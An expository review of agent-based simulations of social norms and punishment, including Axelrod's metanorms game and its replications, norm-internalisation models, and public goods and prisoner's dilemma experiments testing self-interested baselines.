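Separating the traits mattered more when the population contained two unequal groups. Axelrod had simulated a strong group of 20 agents and a weak group of 10, in which a defection hurt only members of the other group. Strong agents lost 3 points when punished, while weak agents lost 9. Prietula and Conway found that with a single trait, neither group developed a real norm against defection. With separate traits, the weak group learned not to harm the strong one, and its average boldness fell to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 7, while the strong group went on defecting. Punishment among self-interested agents can therefore support one group's dominance as well as mutual cooperation, and a researcher who counts only total defections could miss the difference.

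A more recent version of the game gave the agents no fixed rules. *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (2024) used the language model GPT-4 for the agents and gave each one scores for boldness and vengefulness. A principle resembling a metanorm emerged from their discussions. GPT-4 had learned from human writing, where such principles are common, so the result isn't evidence that self-interest alone can produce one.

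### Agents that learn

In Axelrod's program, an unsuccessful agent copies the boldness and vengefulness of a successful one. Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues objected that real agents usually can't observe these traits. For example, a computer in a file-sharing network can detect whether another computer shares a file, but not the rule that determines whether it shares. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore replaced copying with learning from experience.

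Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues, in *Establishing Norms with Metanorms over Interaction Topologies*, describe the method. Each agent keeps three separate scores in every round:

- what it gained by defecting, minus the punishments it received for it
- what it paid to punish defectors and non-punishers
- what it lost because others caught it not punishing

The agent lowers its boldness by 1/7 if the first score is negative and raises it by 1/7 if that score is positive. It raises its vengefulness if it lost more points by not punishing than by punishing, and lowers it if it lost more by punishing. Occasionally it tries a random strategy instead.

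Learning removes one cause of the norm's collapse. In Axelrod's program, vengefulness can drift when nobody defects, because agents still replace one another at random. A learning agent has no reason to change then, because all three of its scores are zero. Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues report that their agents reproduced Axelrod's result and kept the norm better than his did in long runs.

The learning agents still use one trait for both kinds of punishment, so their success doesn't show whether self-interest would support each kind separately. They learn from the total points they lose by punishing, and can't discover that they would lose fewer by punishing only defectors.

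The 2015 study also dropped the assumption that agents know about every violation. In Axelrod's game, an agent can be punished for ignoring a defection that its punisher never saw. Under the revised rule, the punisher must have seen the defection too. If seeing the defection and seeing it ignored are independent events, the expected loss from not punishing falls from 162SV to 162S²V. With full vengefulness, punishing then leaves an agent better off only when S is above 1/9, or about 11 percent, compared with 1.2 percent under the original rule.

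### Who can see whom

In Axelrod's games, every agent can observe all the others, which is unusual outside small groups. Galán, Łatek and Mussavi Rizi (2011), in *Axelrod's Metanorm Games on Networks*, placed 50 agents on networks where they could punish only their direct neighbours. They tested 6,000 networks over 50,000 generations. They counted a norm as established when average boldness was at most 1/7 and average vengefulness at least 6/7, and as collapsed when average boldness was at least 6/7 and average vengefulness at most 1/7.

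The structure of the network strongly affected the outcome. One network spent 95 percent of the time in collapse, and another spent 95 percent of the time with the norm established. The norm did better in networks with many triangles, groups of three agents who are all connected. A metanorm needs triangles because the third agent has to observe both the defector and the agent who failed to punish. When two networks had the same number of triangles, the norm did worse in the one where agents had more neighbours. Extra neighbours give an agent more defectors to punish, but without more triangles, no other agent sees whether it punishes them.

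Learning agents face a related difficulty on scale-free networks, where a few hubs have a very large number of connections. Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues found that these agents could establish the norm on regular grids and on "small-world" networks, which add a few long-distance links to a grid, but not on scale-free networks. A hub has to enforce the norm against far more violations than other agents do. The agents succeeded there only after the researchers changed how the agents adjusted their strategies.

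### How long to run, how often, and what to vary

Binmore judged Axelrod's evidence on norms "woefully inadequate". He had found the simplified ultimatum game very sensitive to small disturbances, and that game is also a simplified version of the norms game. He thought Axelrod's simulations could suggest ideas worth exploring, but that evaluating those ideas required controlled robustness tests designed with the help of theory. Later work on the metanorms game largely supports him.

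Five runs are too few to establish how a simulation usually behaves. If a norm survived in only 55 percent of runs, a researcher would still see it survive in all five about one time in twenty. But more runs of only 100 generations would have made Axelrod's misleading conclusion look more certain, because nearly all populations still had the norm at that point.

To check whether a run is long enough, a researcher can start some populations with the norm fully established and others with it fully collapsed. If mutation is possible, both sets should eventually spend the same share of their time in each state. Until they do, the results depend on the starting point. Plotting the share of runs in each state over time, as Galán and Izquierdo did, also helps, because a single number for the last generation can hide a slow decline.

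The long run isn't always the right period to study. If a generation stands for a month in which people compare results and imitate one another, 300,000 generations represent 25,000 years, and few societies keep the same rules and payoffs for that long. A norm that lasts a few thousand generations might then be stable enough for practical purposes. Galán and Izquierdo accepted that real societies keep changing, but pointed out that the model doesn't define how long a generation is. Some of their changes, including the smaller penalties for not punishing, also made the norm collapse quickly, so in those cases Axelrod's result doesn't hold even over shorter periods.

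Researchers should vary every choice that their theory leaves open. For the metanorms game, these include the selection rule, the treatment of ties, the mutation rate and the size of each payoff. The treatment of ties mattered more than most designers would have expected. A conclusion that holds under only one of several equally reasonable versions of the program applies only to that version.

There are too many combinations to test them all, but simple algebra can show which ones are worth testing. For example, the formula 162SV shows, before any simulation is run, that the incentive to punish depends on how visible defections are. Galán and Izquierdo's mathematical analysis predicted that a greater temptation to defect would strengthen the norm, which few people would have thought to test, and the simulation confirmed it. They checked every such prediction with the full program because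 the algebra treats the agents as identical and leaves out random drift.

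## Running the comparison with agents that internalise norms

To learn whether norms matter, a researcher needs to compare the simulation of norm-free agents with a second one in which agents can internalise norms and everything else stays the same. If norm-free agents cooperate 60 percent of the time, the researcher can't tell from that run alone whether agents with internalised norms would have cooperated 90 percent of the time or also 60. A run without any cooperation is just as hard to interpret, because the payoffs may be so unfavourable that internalised norms wouldn't have helped either.

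### Changing only internalisation

Agents that internalise norms often have other abilities too, such as recognising a norm or being willing to punish. If the researcher adds all of these at once, any one of them could explain a rise in cooperation. Gavrilets and colleagues review a utility function that gives each of four motives its own weight. An agent loses utility when its action differs from what it thinks is right, from what it believes its peers approve of, from what it expects them to do, or from what an authority wants. Setting only the first weight to zero removes the agent's personal norm but leaves its concern for other people's opinions. Setting all four to zero leaves only the material payoff. A researcher who compares only this last agent with one that has all four motives can't tell which motive changed the level of cooperation.

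Taking internalisers out of a population also means replacing them with other agents. If the replacements are defectors, the norm-free run starts at a disadvantage. If they are unconditional cooperators, some agents will cooperate even when nobody is watching, so the run is no longer a clean test of self-interest. One solution is to keep the inherited trait for internalisation, with the same mutation rate, but give it no effect on behaviour.

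The researcher also has to decide whether internalisers can die out. If their share is fixed, the comparison shows how internalised norms affect cooperation. If they reproduce according to their payoffs, it also shows whether they could survive among self-interested agents.

### What to measure

| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Level of cooperation | The share of cooperative moves, counted separately for internalisers and other agents |
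| Speed | The number of rounds before cooperation first passes a chosen level |
| Stability | How long high cooperation lasts, and how often it returns after a collapse |
| Cost of enforcement | The points lost by punishers and by those they punish |
| Conduct when unobserved | The share of cooperative moves when an agent knows that nobody can see it |

Two populations can cooperate equally often and still differ in the other measures. In Axelrod's norms game, for example, each act of punishment removes 11 points in total, so a population that relies on frequent punishment has fewer points than one whose members restrain themselves. Recording how agents behave when unobserved extends the earlier check for hidden norms to the whole population.

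### A small share of internalisers

Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman (2021), in *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize*, asked what keeps people cooperating when nobody is looking. Their agents play a public goods game in groups. In one of their two models, an agent gives up 1 point to contribute, which adds between 3 and 4.5 points to a common pot. The group splits the pot equally among the members it hasn't caught defecting. About half of all actions go unseen, so many defectors still receive a share.

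A self-interested agent compares the cost of contributing with the share it might lose by defecting. Suppose each contribution costs 1 point and produces 3.5 points. If everyone contributes, a share is worth 3.5 points, so the agent does better by contributing when the chance of being caught defecting is above 1/3.5, or about 29 percent. If only a tenth of the group contributes and the group catches half of the defectors, a share is worth about 0.64 points, so the agent does better by defecting even if it is certain to be caught.

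Internalisers make the same calculation, but they learn to discount the cost. An agent contributes when

p × s ≥ (1 − q)c

Here p is the agent's chance of being seen, s is the value of a share in the last round, c is the cost of contributing, and q is the agent's propensity to cooperate. A pure calculator has a q of 0, and an agent with a q of 1 always contributes. In this model, an internaliser's q moves halfway towards 1 if most of the group contributed in the last round, and halfway towards 0 otherwise. Three cooperative rounds therefore raise q from 0 to 7/8. With a share worth 3.5 points, the internaliser then contributes whenever its chance of being seen is above 3.6 percent.

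Odouard and colleagues built two models to check that their results didn't depend on the details of one program. The abstract model has 60 groups of 35 agents. Pairs of groups sometimes fight, and the winner replaces the loser with a copy of itself. A group with twice the average fitness of its rival wins two-thirds of the time. In the naturalistic model, groups forage on a grid of 100 squares, where crowding reduces the food for each agent. More cooperative groups support larger populations, so they split more often and spread across the grid.

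Internalisers start at 2 percent of the population in both models and can die out. Half of the other agents adjust their propensity to cooperate towards whatever has earned them the most, and the other half never change theirs. The control runs use unconditional cooperators instead of internalisers.

#### The effect on cooperation

Adding internalisers raised cooperation most when contributions were moderately productive. Agents acted against their own strategy 5 percent of the time, so some cooperation occurred by mistake. Across most of this moderate range, internalisers at least doubled the cooperation above that 5 percent. For example, if cooperation was 15 percent without them, it would be at least 25 percent with them. The gain was largest when internalisers made up only about a tenth of the population.

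In an earlier version of the abstract model, the main difference was speed. Cooperation stayed at around 5 percent until a chance increase in cooperative agents tipped the population to around 95 percent. The table compares runs that started with 2 percent internalisers with runs that started with 2 percent unconditional cooperators.

| Points produced per point contributed | Result within 50,000 rounds |
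|---|---|
| 3 or less | No run reached high cooperation |
| 3.25 | Runs with internalisers reached it almost twice as often |
| 3.5 to 4.25 | All runs but one reached it, and those with internalisers did so sooner |

The change from low to high cooperation took about 200 rounds with or without internalisers, so they only made it start sooner. A researcher who recorded just the final level of cooperation would have found no effect at ratios of 3.5 and above.

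#### Polarising, catalysing and stabilising

Internalisers polarise groups because they follow the majority. They raise cooperation in groups where most members contribute and let it fall elsewhere. In the earlier naturalistic model, some groups consisted mostly of internalisers but had cooperation below 80 percent. In 87 percent of these cases, cooperation was below 20 percent. In the later version, groups with many internalisers did not cooperate more on average, but their levels of cooperation varied more from group to group.

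These differences help cooperation spread when it is rare. While most agents defect, internalisers defect too, so their trait does not disadvantage them and their numbers can grow by chance. In some groups, cooperators then happen to become the majority, and the internalisers raise cooperation further. These groups outcompete the rest. The effect was stronger in the naturalistic model, perhaps because distance allowed neighbouring regions to remain different.

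Internalisers also stabilise cooperation once a group has achieved it. In the later abstract model, Odouard and colleagues found that when most members of a group were cooperating, most still cooperated in the next period 96 percent of the time in groups with more than 20 percent internalisers, and 76 percent of the time in groups with fewer.

Most of the extra cooperation came from agents that were not internalisers. As more members contribute, a share of the pot becomes more valuable, and self-interested agents have more to lose if the group catches them. A few internalisers can therefore make cooperation profitable for everyone else. This is a problem for any study that infers motives from behaviour, because agents without norms may be cooperating only because other agents have them.

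When cooperation is high, internalisers contribute in many situations where others defect unseen, so they earn less and become rarer. Cooperation eventually falls, internalisers stop declining, and the cycle can begin again. This also explains why internalisers helped most when contributions were moderately productive. They could make up a third of the population without contributing much when contributions produced little, but contributed so often when contributions produced a lot that few of them survived.

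#### What the control leaves out

The control runs contained unconditional cooperators, and other agents could inherit a fixed propensity to cooperate above zero. Both kinds of agent sometimes contribute when they would earn more by defecting. The comparison therefore measures what a learned, conditional norm adds to fixed altruism. A comparison with strictly norm-free agents would need a third run in which every agent's q stays at zero.

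Internalisers also had an effect only because the models included both punishment and groups that lasted from one round to the next. A comparison run without either might have suggested that internalised norms are useless. Biologists disagree about how strongly selection between groups has shaped human behaviour, so running both populations with and without competition between groups would show how much of the effect depends on it.

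### How selection for payoffs can produce internalised norms

*Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization* (Gavrilets and Richerson, 2017) starts with agents that give norms almost no weight and lets that weight evolve. The agents decide whether to join a collective action and whether to punish free riders. NIMBioS, a research institute for mathematical biology, describes two kinds of collective action in the model. In "us-vs.-nature" situations, groups hunt or defend themselves against predators. In "us-vs.-them" situations, they compete with other groups for things such as territory.

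Lozano, Gavrilets and Sánchez (2020), in *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies*, give the utility function for the decision to cooperate:

u = (1 − η)π + ηvx

This is the earlier formula U = π + wN in another form, with x (1 for cooperating, 0 for not) in place of N and the weight w equal to ηv/(1 − η). The inherited trait η, between 0 and 1, measures how far the agent has internalised the norm, and v is the value the norm assigns to cooperating. Agents use u to choose their actions, but selection depends on material results, so an agent gains no offspring from feeling satisfied after an unprofitable action.

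If cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by L points, the agent cooperates when η is above L/(L + v). When v is 1 and the loss is 1 point, η must exceed 0.5. If punishment reduces the loss to 0.1 points, η only has to exceed about 0.09. If punishment is so common that defecting earns less than cooperating, even an agent with an η of zero cooperates.

Within a group, internalisers earn less than members who profit from their efforts, so selection among individuals works against them. But groups leave descendants in proportion to their collective effort, which favours groups with more internalisers. Gavrilets and Richerson found that internalisation evolved under a wide range of conditions. It evolved much more easily, and changed behaviour more, when the norm encouraged members to punish free riders. A norm that encouraged only participation was not effective.

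Most agents ended up with intermediate levels of internalisation. Some populations also contained a few "oversocialized" agents, who would make even extreme sacrifices for the group, and a few "undersocialized" ones, who ignored norms completely. A comparison run that gives every internaliser the same weight would not reproduce this variety.

### Valuing cooperation and valuing punishment

*Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity* (Kido and Takezawa, 2024) extended this model to two kinds of norm. An injunctive norm states what people should do, and a descriptive norm is what most of the group does. Each agent inherits a separate sensitivity to each kind. The population has 500 groups of 16 agents. Each group plays 40 rounds per generation, and half its members move to other groups between generations.

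The researchers varied the values that the injunctive norm placed on cooperating and on punishing, each from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They ran 25 simulations of 30,000 generations for each of the 121 combinations. When the norm valued punishing sufficiently more than cooperating, over 80 percent of agents cooperated and between 30 and 50 percent punished. The agents' average sensitivity to the injunctive norm settled between 0.2 and 0.4.

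A norm that strongly valued cooperation could prevent it. With cooperation valued at 1 and punishment at 0.5, only about 3 percent of agents cooperated. Kido and Takezawa suggest that free riders exploited agents who had internalised such a norm. Agents who internalise a norm of punishment also lose some payoff, but they change what is profitable for everyone around them. Successful populations contained "vigilantes", who had strongly internalised the norm of punishing, and selfish agents, who cooperated to avoid punishment. In a typical run, most members of a group cooperated if more than half of them punished.

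In this design's norm-free comparison, the injunctive norm gives no value to either action and agents can't internalise descriptive norms. Utility then depends only on the material payoff, whatever sensitivity to norms an agent has inherited. Cooperation did not evolve under those conditions, so self-interest alone was not enough to produce it in this game, where half of each group leaves every generation and agents do not reciprocate with individual partners.

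Sensitivity to descriptive norms, or conformity, did not evolve when it started near zero. Kido and Takezawa then assumed that people had already become conformists for other reasons, such as the benefit of copying useful skills, and started this sensitivity at an average of about 0.3. Cooperation evolved under many more norms. The injunctive norm that had produced 3 percent cooperation now produced more than 70 percent. Even when the injunctive norm valued neither action, cooperation reached about 60 percent.

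Populations first cooperated through conformity, with members copying one another, and many later switched to cooperation supported by punishment. Populations that ended up relying on punishment averaged about 86 percent cooperation, compared with 39 percent for those that still relied on conformity. A researcher who examined only the last generation might conclude that conformity had played no part, because by then it had often almost disappeared.

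### The costs of internalisation

An agent that follows a norm gives up whatever it could have gained by breaking it unseen. Internalising the norm may have a further disadvantage, such as the effort of learning it, though it can save the agent from calculating which action benefits it most. Odouard and colleagues think this further disadvantage may be small if people already had the ability to copy useful behaviour and could apply it to norms.

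In a model where agents fight over what they have produced together, Lozano and colleagues subtract 0.1(1 − η) from an agent's fitness for calculating payoffs and 0.1η for internalising the norm. Because the two rates are equal, every agent loses 0.1 and the deductions cannot favour either kind of agent. Testing whether the benefits of internalisation outweigh the loss of fitness would require different rates.

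The same model shows why a researcher should record who cooperates. Winning a fight raises an agent's rank by one point, and losing lowers it by one. The higher-ranked agent wins 90 percent of the time and takes the loser's latest payoff. When ranks had no limits, about half the population cooperated with very little internalisation, but the cooperators were mostly low-ranked, and high-ranked agents took what they produced. With limits on the differences in rank, agents moved up and down more often, internalisation increased substantially, and large parts of the population cooperated.

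When ranks are unlimited, an average level of internalisation close to zero can still determine whether agents with low ranks cooperate. These agents care less about their material payoff in this model because they expect to lose it. In a group of eight where half the members cooperate, contributing lowers an agent's payoff by about 0.75 points, but an agent with a rank of −10 multiplies that loss by only 0.0067 when deciding. It will therefore cooperate if its η is above about half a percent. Half the population cooperated with unlimited ranks, and a comparison run with η fixed at exactly zero would show whether they still do so without internalised norms.

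### Internalisers and utility calculators in a service market

A 2015 simulation compared agents that internalise norms with agents that only calculate utility, in a market for web services. Agents need services that others can provide, but providing one occupies an agent for some time. A self-interested agent does best by using other agents' services and never offering its own.

The market had 50 agents and ran for 20,000 steps. The number of internalisers ranged from 0 to 50 in increments of ten, with results averaged over 25 runs. The calculators learned from experience which action gave the highest payoff, and chose at random a quarter of the time. Punishing an agent of either kind took 1 unit from the punisher and 4 from the target. The calculators had no reason to punish anyone, since they gained nothing from it.

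Internalisers tracked how important each norm seemed, based on how often others obeyed, broke, or enforced it. At first they obeyed a norm only if the risk of punishment was high enough. Once the norm's importance reached its maximum and they had made the same decision ten times in a row, they began to obey automatically. They could abandon an internalised norm if it lost all its importance and another norm replaced it.

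The two possible norms were to share whenever asked and to share only when the service would be of high quality. The designers changed the conditions during the run to alter which norm was more useful. At step 2,000, for example, they cut each provider's capacity from unlimited to three clients. The internalisers adapted after some failed transactions, and the share of successful transactions rose in proportion to the number of internalisers.

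The two kinds of agent differed in much more than internalisation. The internalisers knew both norms from the start, could recognise when a norm was losing support, and punished violators without considering what they would lose by it. The calculators did none of this. Any of these differences could have raised the number of successful transactions. A closer comparison would set the internalisers against otherwise identical agents that recognise norms and punish violators but never obey automatically. The internalisers also couldn't die out, so the result doesn't show whether they would survive competition with calculators.

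A separate test with only these norm-recognising agents shows that the capacity to internalise norms is not enough for a population to adopt them. When no agent knew the norms at the start, the population never recognised any, but when 10 percent knew them, the norms spread. The designers supplied the norms, so the simulation can show how a norm spreads but not why agents would have invented it.

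### When internalised norms don't help

Conformists can make widespread defection more persistent. In the earlier naturalistic model of Odouard and colleagues, groups where most members defected changed to majority cooperation in 7.3 percent of cases if they had few internalisers, but in only 1.7 percent if they had many. These internalisers return to calculating their own payoff, which is usually higher for defecting when cooperation is low, but they don't become committed to defection. Kido and Takezawa's conformists, by contrast, gain utility from defecting when most others defect, even if cooperating would give them a higher payoff.

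Whether cooperation emerges can also depend on how agents acquire their behaviour. Kido and Takezawa normally gave each new generation random starting behaviour, so some groups could begin with many cooperators. When children instead copied their parents' behaviour, conformity prevented cooperation from emerging once defection was established. Kido and Takezawa also report that theoretical studies disagree about whether conformity and cooperation evolve together.

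Lehmann and Feldman's 2008 model also let the tendency to learn from others evolve, but its results differed from those of Odouard and colleagues, who think this is probably because the earlier model reshuffled its groups every round and had no punishment. The disagreement therefore seems to be about which conditions a comparison run should include. A researcher who wants to apply Odouard and colleagues' result to people has to show that those people's groups are similarly stable.

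Internalisation can support harmful norms as well as useful ones. Boyd and Richerson showed in 1992 that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, including behaviour that harms the group. In the models of Gavrilets and Richerson and of Kido and Takezawa, the injunctive norm could only encourage cooperation or punishment of free riders, and its content never changed. These models can explain how agents come to internalise a norm that helps their group, but not why the group has that norm. A researcher could add a norm requiring an act that lowers an agent's payoff and benefits no one, and check whether selection removes the agents who internalise it.

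## Checking the self-interested baseline against people

A model in which everyone is norm-free can predict what a group of people will do even if most of them are not selfish, but it can also be badly wrong when only a minority are unselfish. In *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?*, Camerer and Fehr (2006) argue that the outcome depends on whether the situation gives selfish people a reason to imitate unselfish ones, or the reverse. The selfish type is "Economic Man", the rational, self-regarding person of standard economic theory. The unselfish type in their examples is the strong reciprocator, who gives something up to reward cooperation and punish norm violations, even with no later gain.

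### When one type imitates the other

In Camerer and Fehr's simplest example, two people can exchange goods, and each has something that the other values more. Each would do best by keeping their own good and receiving the other's, so the exchange is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose it has Axelrod's payoffs, and three-quarters of the population are strong reciprocators with Bicchieri's kind of utility and a sensitivity of k = 1, while the rest are selfish.

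If both people act at the same time, a reciprocator cooperates only when the other person is more than 80 percent likely to cooperate. A quarter of the players are selfish and always defect, so that chance is at most 75 percent, and the reciprocators defect too. The norm-free model then predicts everyone's behaviour correctly, although it describes the motives of only the selfish quarter.

The result changes if one person hands over their good first. A selfish second mover always defects, while a reciprocator copies the first mover. Three-quarters of this population are reciprocators, so a selfish first mover expects 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and therefore cooperates. Selfish first movers cooperate whenever the share of reciprocators is above a third. Reciprocators who move first also mind being exploited, so they cooperate only when the share is above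 two-thirds. In this population, every first mover cooperates, and so do three-quarters of second movers.

Repetition can have the same effect when both players move at once. In another of Camerer and Fehr's examples, the game lasts ten rounds and 51 percent of players are strong reciprocators. Suppose the reciprocators cooperate until their partner defects. A selfish player will defect in round ten, but may also defect in round nine. With Axelrod's payoffs, defecting in both rounds earns 5 points and then 1, for a total of 6. Waiting until round ten earns 3 points in round nine, then 5 against a reciprocator or 1 against another selfish player. The expected total is 3 + 0.51 × 5 + 0.49 × 1 = 6.04, so waiting is slightly better.

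Defecting even earlier would lose more, so everyone cooperates for nine rounds. Someone who watched only those rounds could not tell the two types apart. If all the players were selfish and knew it, they would defect from the start and earn 10 points each. Here a selfish player expects about 30.

Competition can instead make reciprocators behave like selfish players. In a market version of the ultimatum game, a buyer offers a price for a good worth 100 to the buyer and nothing to the seller. A selfish seller would accept any positive price, but many people refuse a low one. Prices are about 40 with a single seller and fall to between 5 and 10 when five sellers compete.

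The sellers need not have become more selfish. Suppose each has an 80 percent chance of refusing a price of 5, and all would accept 40. With one seller, the buyer expects 0.2 × 95 = 19 from offering 5, compared with 60 from offering 40. With five sellers, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one accepts 5, so the buyer expects about 64 from offering it. Refusing also no longer punishes the buyer, who can deal with someone else, so even sellers who resent the offer have a reason to take it. A norm-free simulation could predict this price well, but that would not be evidence that real sellers have no norm of fairness.

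### A small chance of meeting a reciprocator

Reciprocators were a majority in the ten-round example. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) proves that a much smaller chance of meeting one can sustain cooperation among selfish players in a long game, even if they know which round is last.

In the main model, the second player thinks there is a small probability, p, that the first can only play tit for tat, and that otherwise the first is rational and selfish. If the first player ever defects when tit for tat would have cooperated, the second knows the first is selfish, and backward induction leads both to defect in every remaining round. A selfish first player therefore has a reputation to protect. Defecting brings one large payoff, while imitating tit for tat keeps open the chance of many rounds of cooperation. The second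 player, who expects tit for tat from either type, also does well to cooperate until the end is near.

To find out how near, Kreps and colleagues set the payoff for mutual defection at 0 and the payoff for mutual cooperation at 1. They call the temptation payoff a and the lone cooperator's payoff b, which is negative. A selfish first player is certain to imitate tit for tat as long as the number of rounds left is more than

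(2a − 4b + 2p)/p

Axelrod's payoffs become a = 2 and b = −0.5 on this scale. If p is 10 percent, the formula gives a limit of 62 rounds. In a game of 200 rounds, the first player therefore imitates tit for tat for at least the first 138. The limit doesn't depend on the length of the game, so the uncertain period is only a small part of a game of 2,000 rounds. If p is 1 percent, the limit rises to 602.

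These limits are cautious. For one set of payoffs, the calculation allows defection in the last ten rounds even if the first player is certain to be a tit-for-tat player, although defection should then occur only in the last round. The game can also have several equilibria. Kreps and colleagues showed that both players cooperate until roughly this limit in any equilibrium where no other equilibrium would make one player better off without making the other worse off.

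Cooperation can continue even when both players are selfish and each knows that the other is, as long as this isn't common knowledge. Common knowledge would require each to know that the other knows, and so on without end. The first player may imitate tit for tat in the hope of deceiving the second. The second may see through this and still play along, because pretending to be deceived brings a higher payoff than exposing the trick.

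Cooperation also depends on what players are uncertain about. Kreps and colleagues considered players who might enjoy mutual cooperation more than exploiting a cooperator. Both players defect throughout if only one player's enjoyment is in doubt, but long cooperation is possible if both are in doubt and each expects it from the other. Andreoni and Miller tested the 1982 model directly in an experiment, reported in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, and found that it appeared to predict behaviour well.

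Selfish people in a population that includes reciprocators would cooperate for most of a repeated game. A simulation that contains only selfish agents who know one another to be selfish leaves out this reason to cooperate, so its agents may defect from the first round. A researcher can check for this by adding a few reciprocators and seeing whether the selfish agents change their behaviour.

### Contributions with and without punishment

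Public goods experiments test whether people in groups behave as the norm-free model predicts. For *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) recruited 112 students in Zurich, none of whom studied economics. They played in anonymous groups of four. In each round, every member received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so it returned 1.6 tokens to the group but cost its contributor a net 0.6. If everyone contributed everything, each member earned 32 tokens, compared with 20 if no one contributed.

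All the students played ten rounds in which they could punish one another and ten in which they could not. In the rounds with punishment, they saw what each member had contributed and could then assign up to ten points to any of them. Each point reduced the target's earnings from that round by a tenth. The first point reduced the punisher's own earnings by 1 token, and ten points reduced them by 30.

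Some groups kept the same members throughout, while others changed at random each round. Even in the fixed groups, the computer shuffled the order of the displayed contributions, so nobody could follow one person's record across rounds. The players knew which round was the last, so selfish players should have contributed nothing and punished nobody in any condition. The table shows the average contributions.

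| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed groups, all rounds** | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| **Fixed groups, last round** | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| **Changing groups, all rounds** | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| **Changing groups, last round** | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Without punishment, the norm-free prediction is fairly accurate by the last round, when 53 percent of players in fixed groups and 75 percent of those in changing groups contributed nothing. With punishment, the prediction fails, since 82.5 percent of players in fixed groups contributed all 20 tokens in the last round. Because the same people played both versions, we can't conclude from their low contributions without punishment that they were selfish.

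Players punished low contributors most. In the fixed groups, someone who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average and lost about two-thirds of that round's earnings as a result. A selfish person in a fixed group who did not reason all the way back from the last round might punish to raise later contributions. That motive is much weaker in the changing groups, where players had less than a 0.05 percent chance of meeting the same three people in the next round.

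Contributions rose as soon as punishment became possible, before anyone had used it. This suggests that some people contributed to avoid being punished, as a selfish person would. Fehr and Gächter describe a model in which a minority of fair-minded people who punish can bring about full cooperation. Without punishment, a selfish minority can prevent a fair-minded majority from cooperating.

Unlike Axelrod's norms game, the experiment had no selection against punishers, so it shows that people arrive willing to punish but not how they became willing. Ten rounds also can't show whether people would stay willing if unsuccessful punishers began to imitate those who never punished.

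### Groups that punish cooperators

Some people also punish those who contribute more than they do. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a similar experiment with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 participant pools, most in different countries. Participants played in groups of four for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. Each point of punishment cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3.

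Antisocial punishment means punishing someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher. It occurred everywhere but was rare in places such as Boston and Melbourne. In others, people punished high contributors as severely as low ones. Participants contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment. These four cities show how much the effect of punishment varied, in average tokens contributed out of 20.

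| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

In five of the 16 groups of participants, the option to punish made no significant difference to contributions. Participants in Melbourne contributed the least without punishment, so a researcher could not have predicted from that condition how well they would cooperate when they could punish.

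Revenge probably explains part of the pattern. People who had been punished in one round tended to punish cooperators more in the next, perhaps because they guessed that the cooperators had punished them. Antisocial punishment was more severe in countries with a weaker rule of law and in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. These are correlations among student samples, and Herrmann and colleagues could not establish what caused the differences.

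The norm-free model predicts no punishment here, but replacing its agents with strong reciprocators would not be enough to reproduce the results. The design of Axelrod's norms game rules out antisocial punishment. A simulation meant to represent people should let agents punish anyone and record whom they choose.

### Cooperation for long-term gain

When games have no known last round, self-interest explains more of the cooperation. *Who cooperates in repeated games* (Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand, 2014) analysed the choices of 278 people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player could pay 2 units to give their partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 units, depending on the version. After each round the game continued with probability 7/8, and each intended move had a 1/8 chance of being reversed. When the benefit was 3 units, the only equilibrium was for both players to defect throughout. The other three versions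 also had equilibria with cooperation.

Afterwards, each person divided $6 between themselves and someone who would take part in a later experiment. Economists call this a dictator game, because the recipient has no say. People who gave more cooperated more in the version where cooperation could not be an equilibrium. In the other versions, the amount they gave did not predict how often they cooperated.

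Most people also said that long-term earnings mattered more to them than helping their partner, doing the morally right thing or avoiding upsetting anyone. Dreber and colleagues then tested a model in which people dislike unequal outcomes, and it explained the strategies no better than the assumption that people maximise money. Where cooperation paid well, the main departure from that assumption was that too many people always defected, which made them less cooperative than self-interest would have.

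Giving money to a stranger measures benevolence rather than a norm of returning cooperation. But two earlier studies that Dreber and colleagues cite tested for that norm more directly by varying whether players knew the current round was the last. Both concluded that most players were selfish.

These results are compatible with Fehr and Gächter's. If a game is likely to continue and cooperation is an equilibrium, a selfish person has much the same reason to cooperate as a reciprocator, so differences in motive may hardly affect behaviour. Those differences are easier to see when the game has a known end or when people can punish at a cost to themselves. Testing the norm-free baseline only in long repeated games therefore favours it.

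### Confusion or conditional cooperation

Some of the apparent altruism in public goods experiments may be a mistake. People usually begin by contributing around half of their tokens, and contributions then decline. A selfish person who didn't understand the game might contribute at first and stop after learning that keeping the tokens pays better. Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, call this the "confused learners" hypothesis and test it on data from 237 public goods games.

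If people are learning from their earnings, they should learn faster when their own choices affect those earnings more. A person loses 0.6 tokens for each token contributed if it returns 0.4 to them, but only 0.2 if it returns 0.8, and the smaller loss is harder to notice while other people's contributions keep changing. Burton-Chellew and West found that contributions did decline faster when people had more influence over their own payoffs.

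*Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games* (Nax, 2015) reports three results that support the same view. A rule of learning to increase one's own income explained individual behaviour best. Conditional cooperation disappeared when the consequences of cooperating were clearer. Any concern people had for others' payoffs was more antisocial than prosocial, which fits the punishment of cooperators better than widespread altruism.

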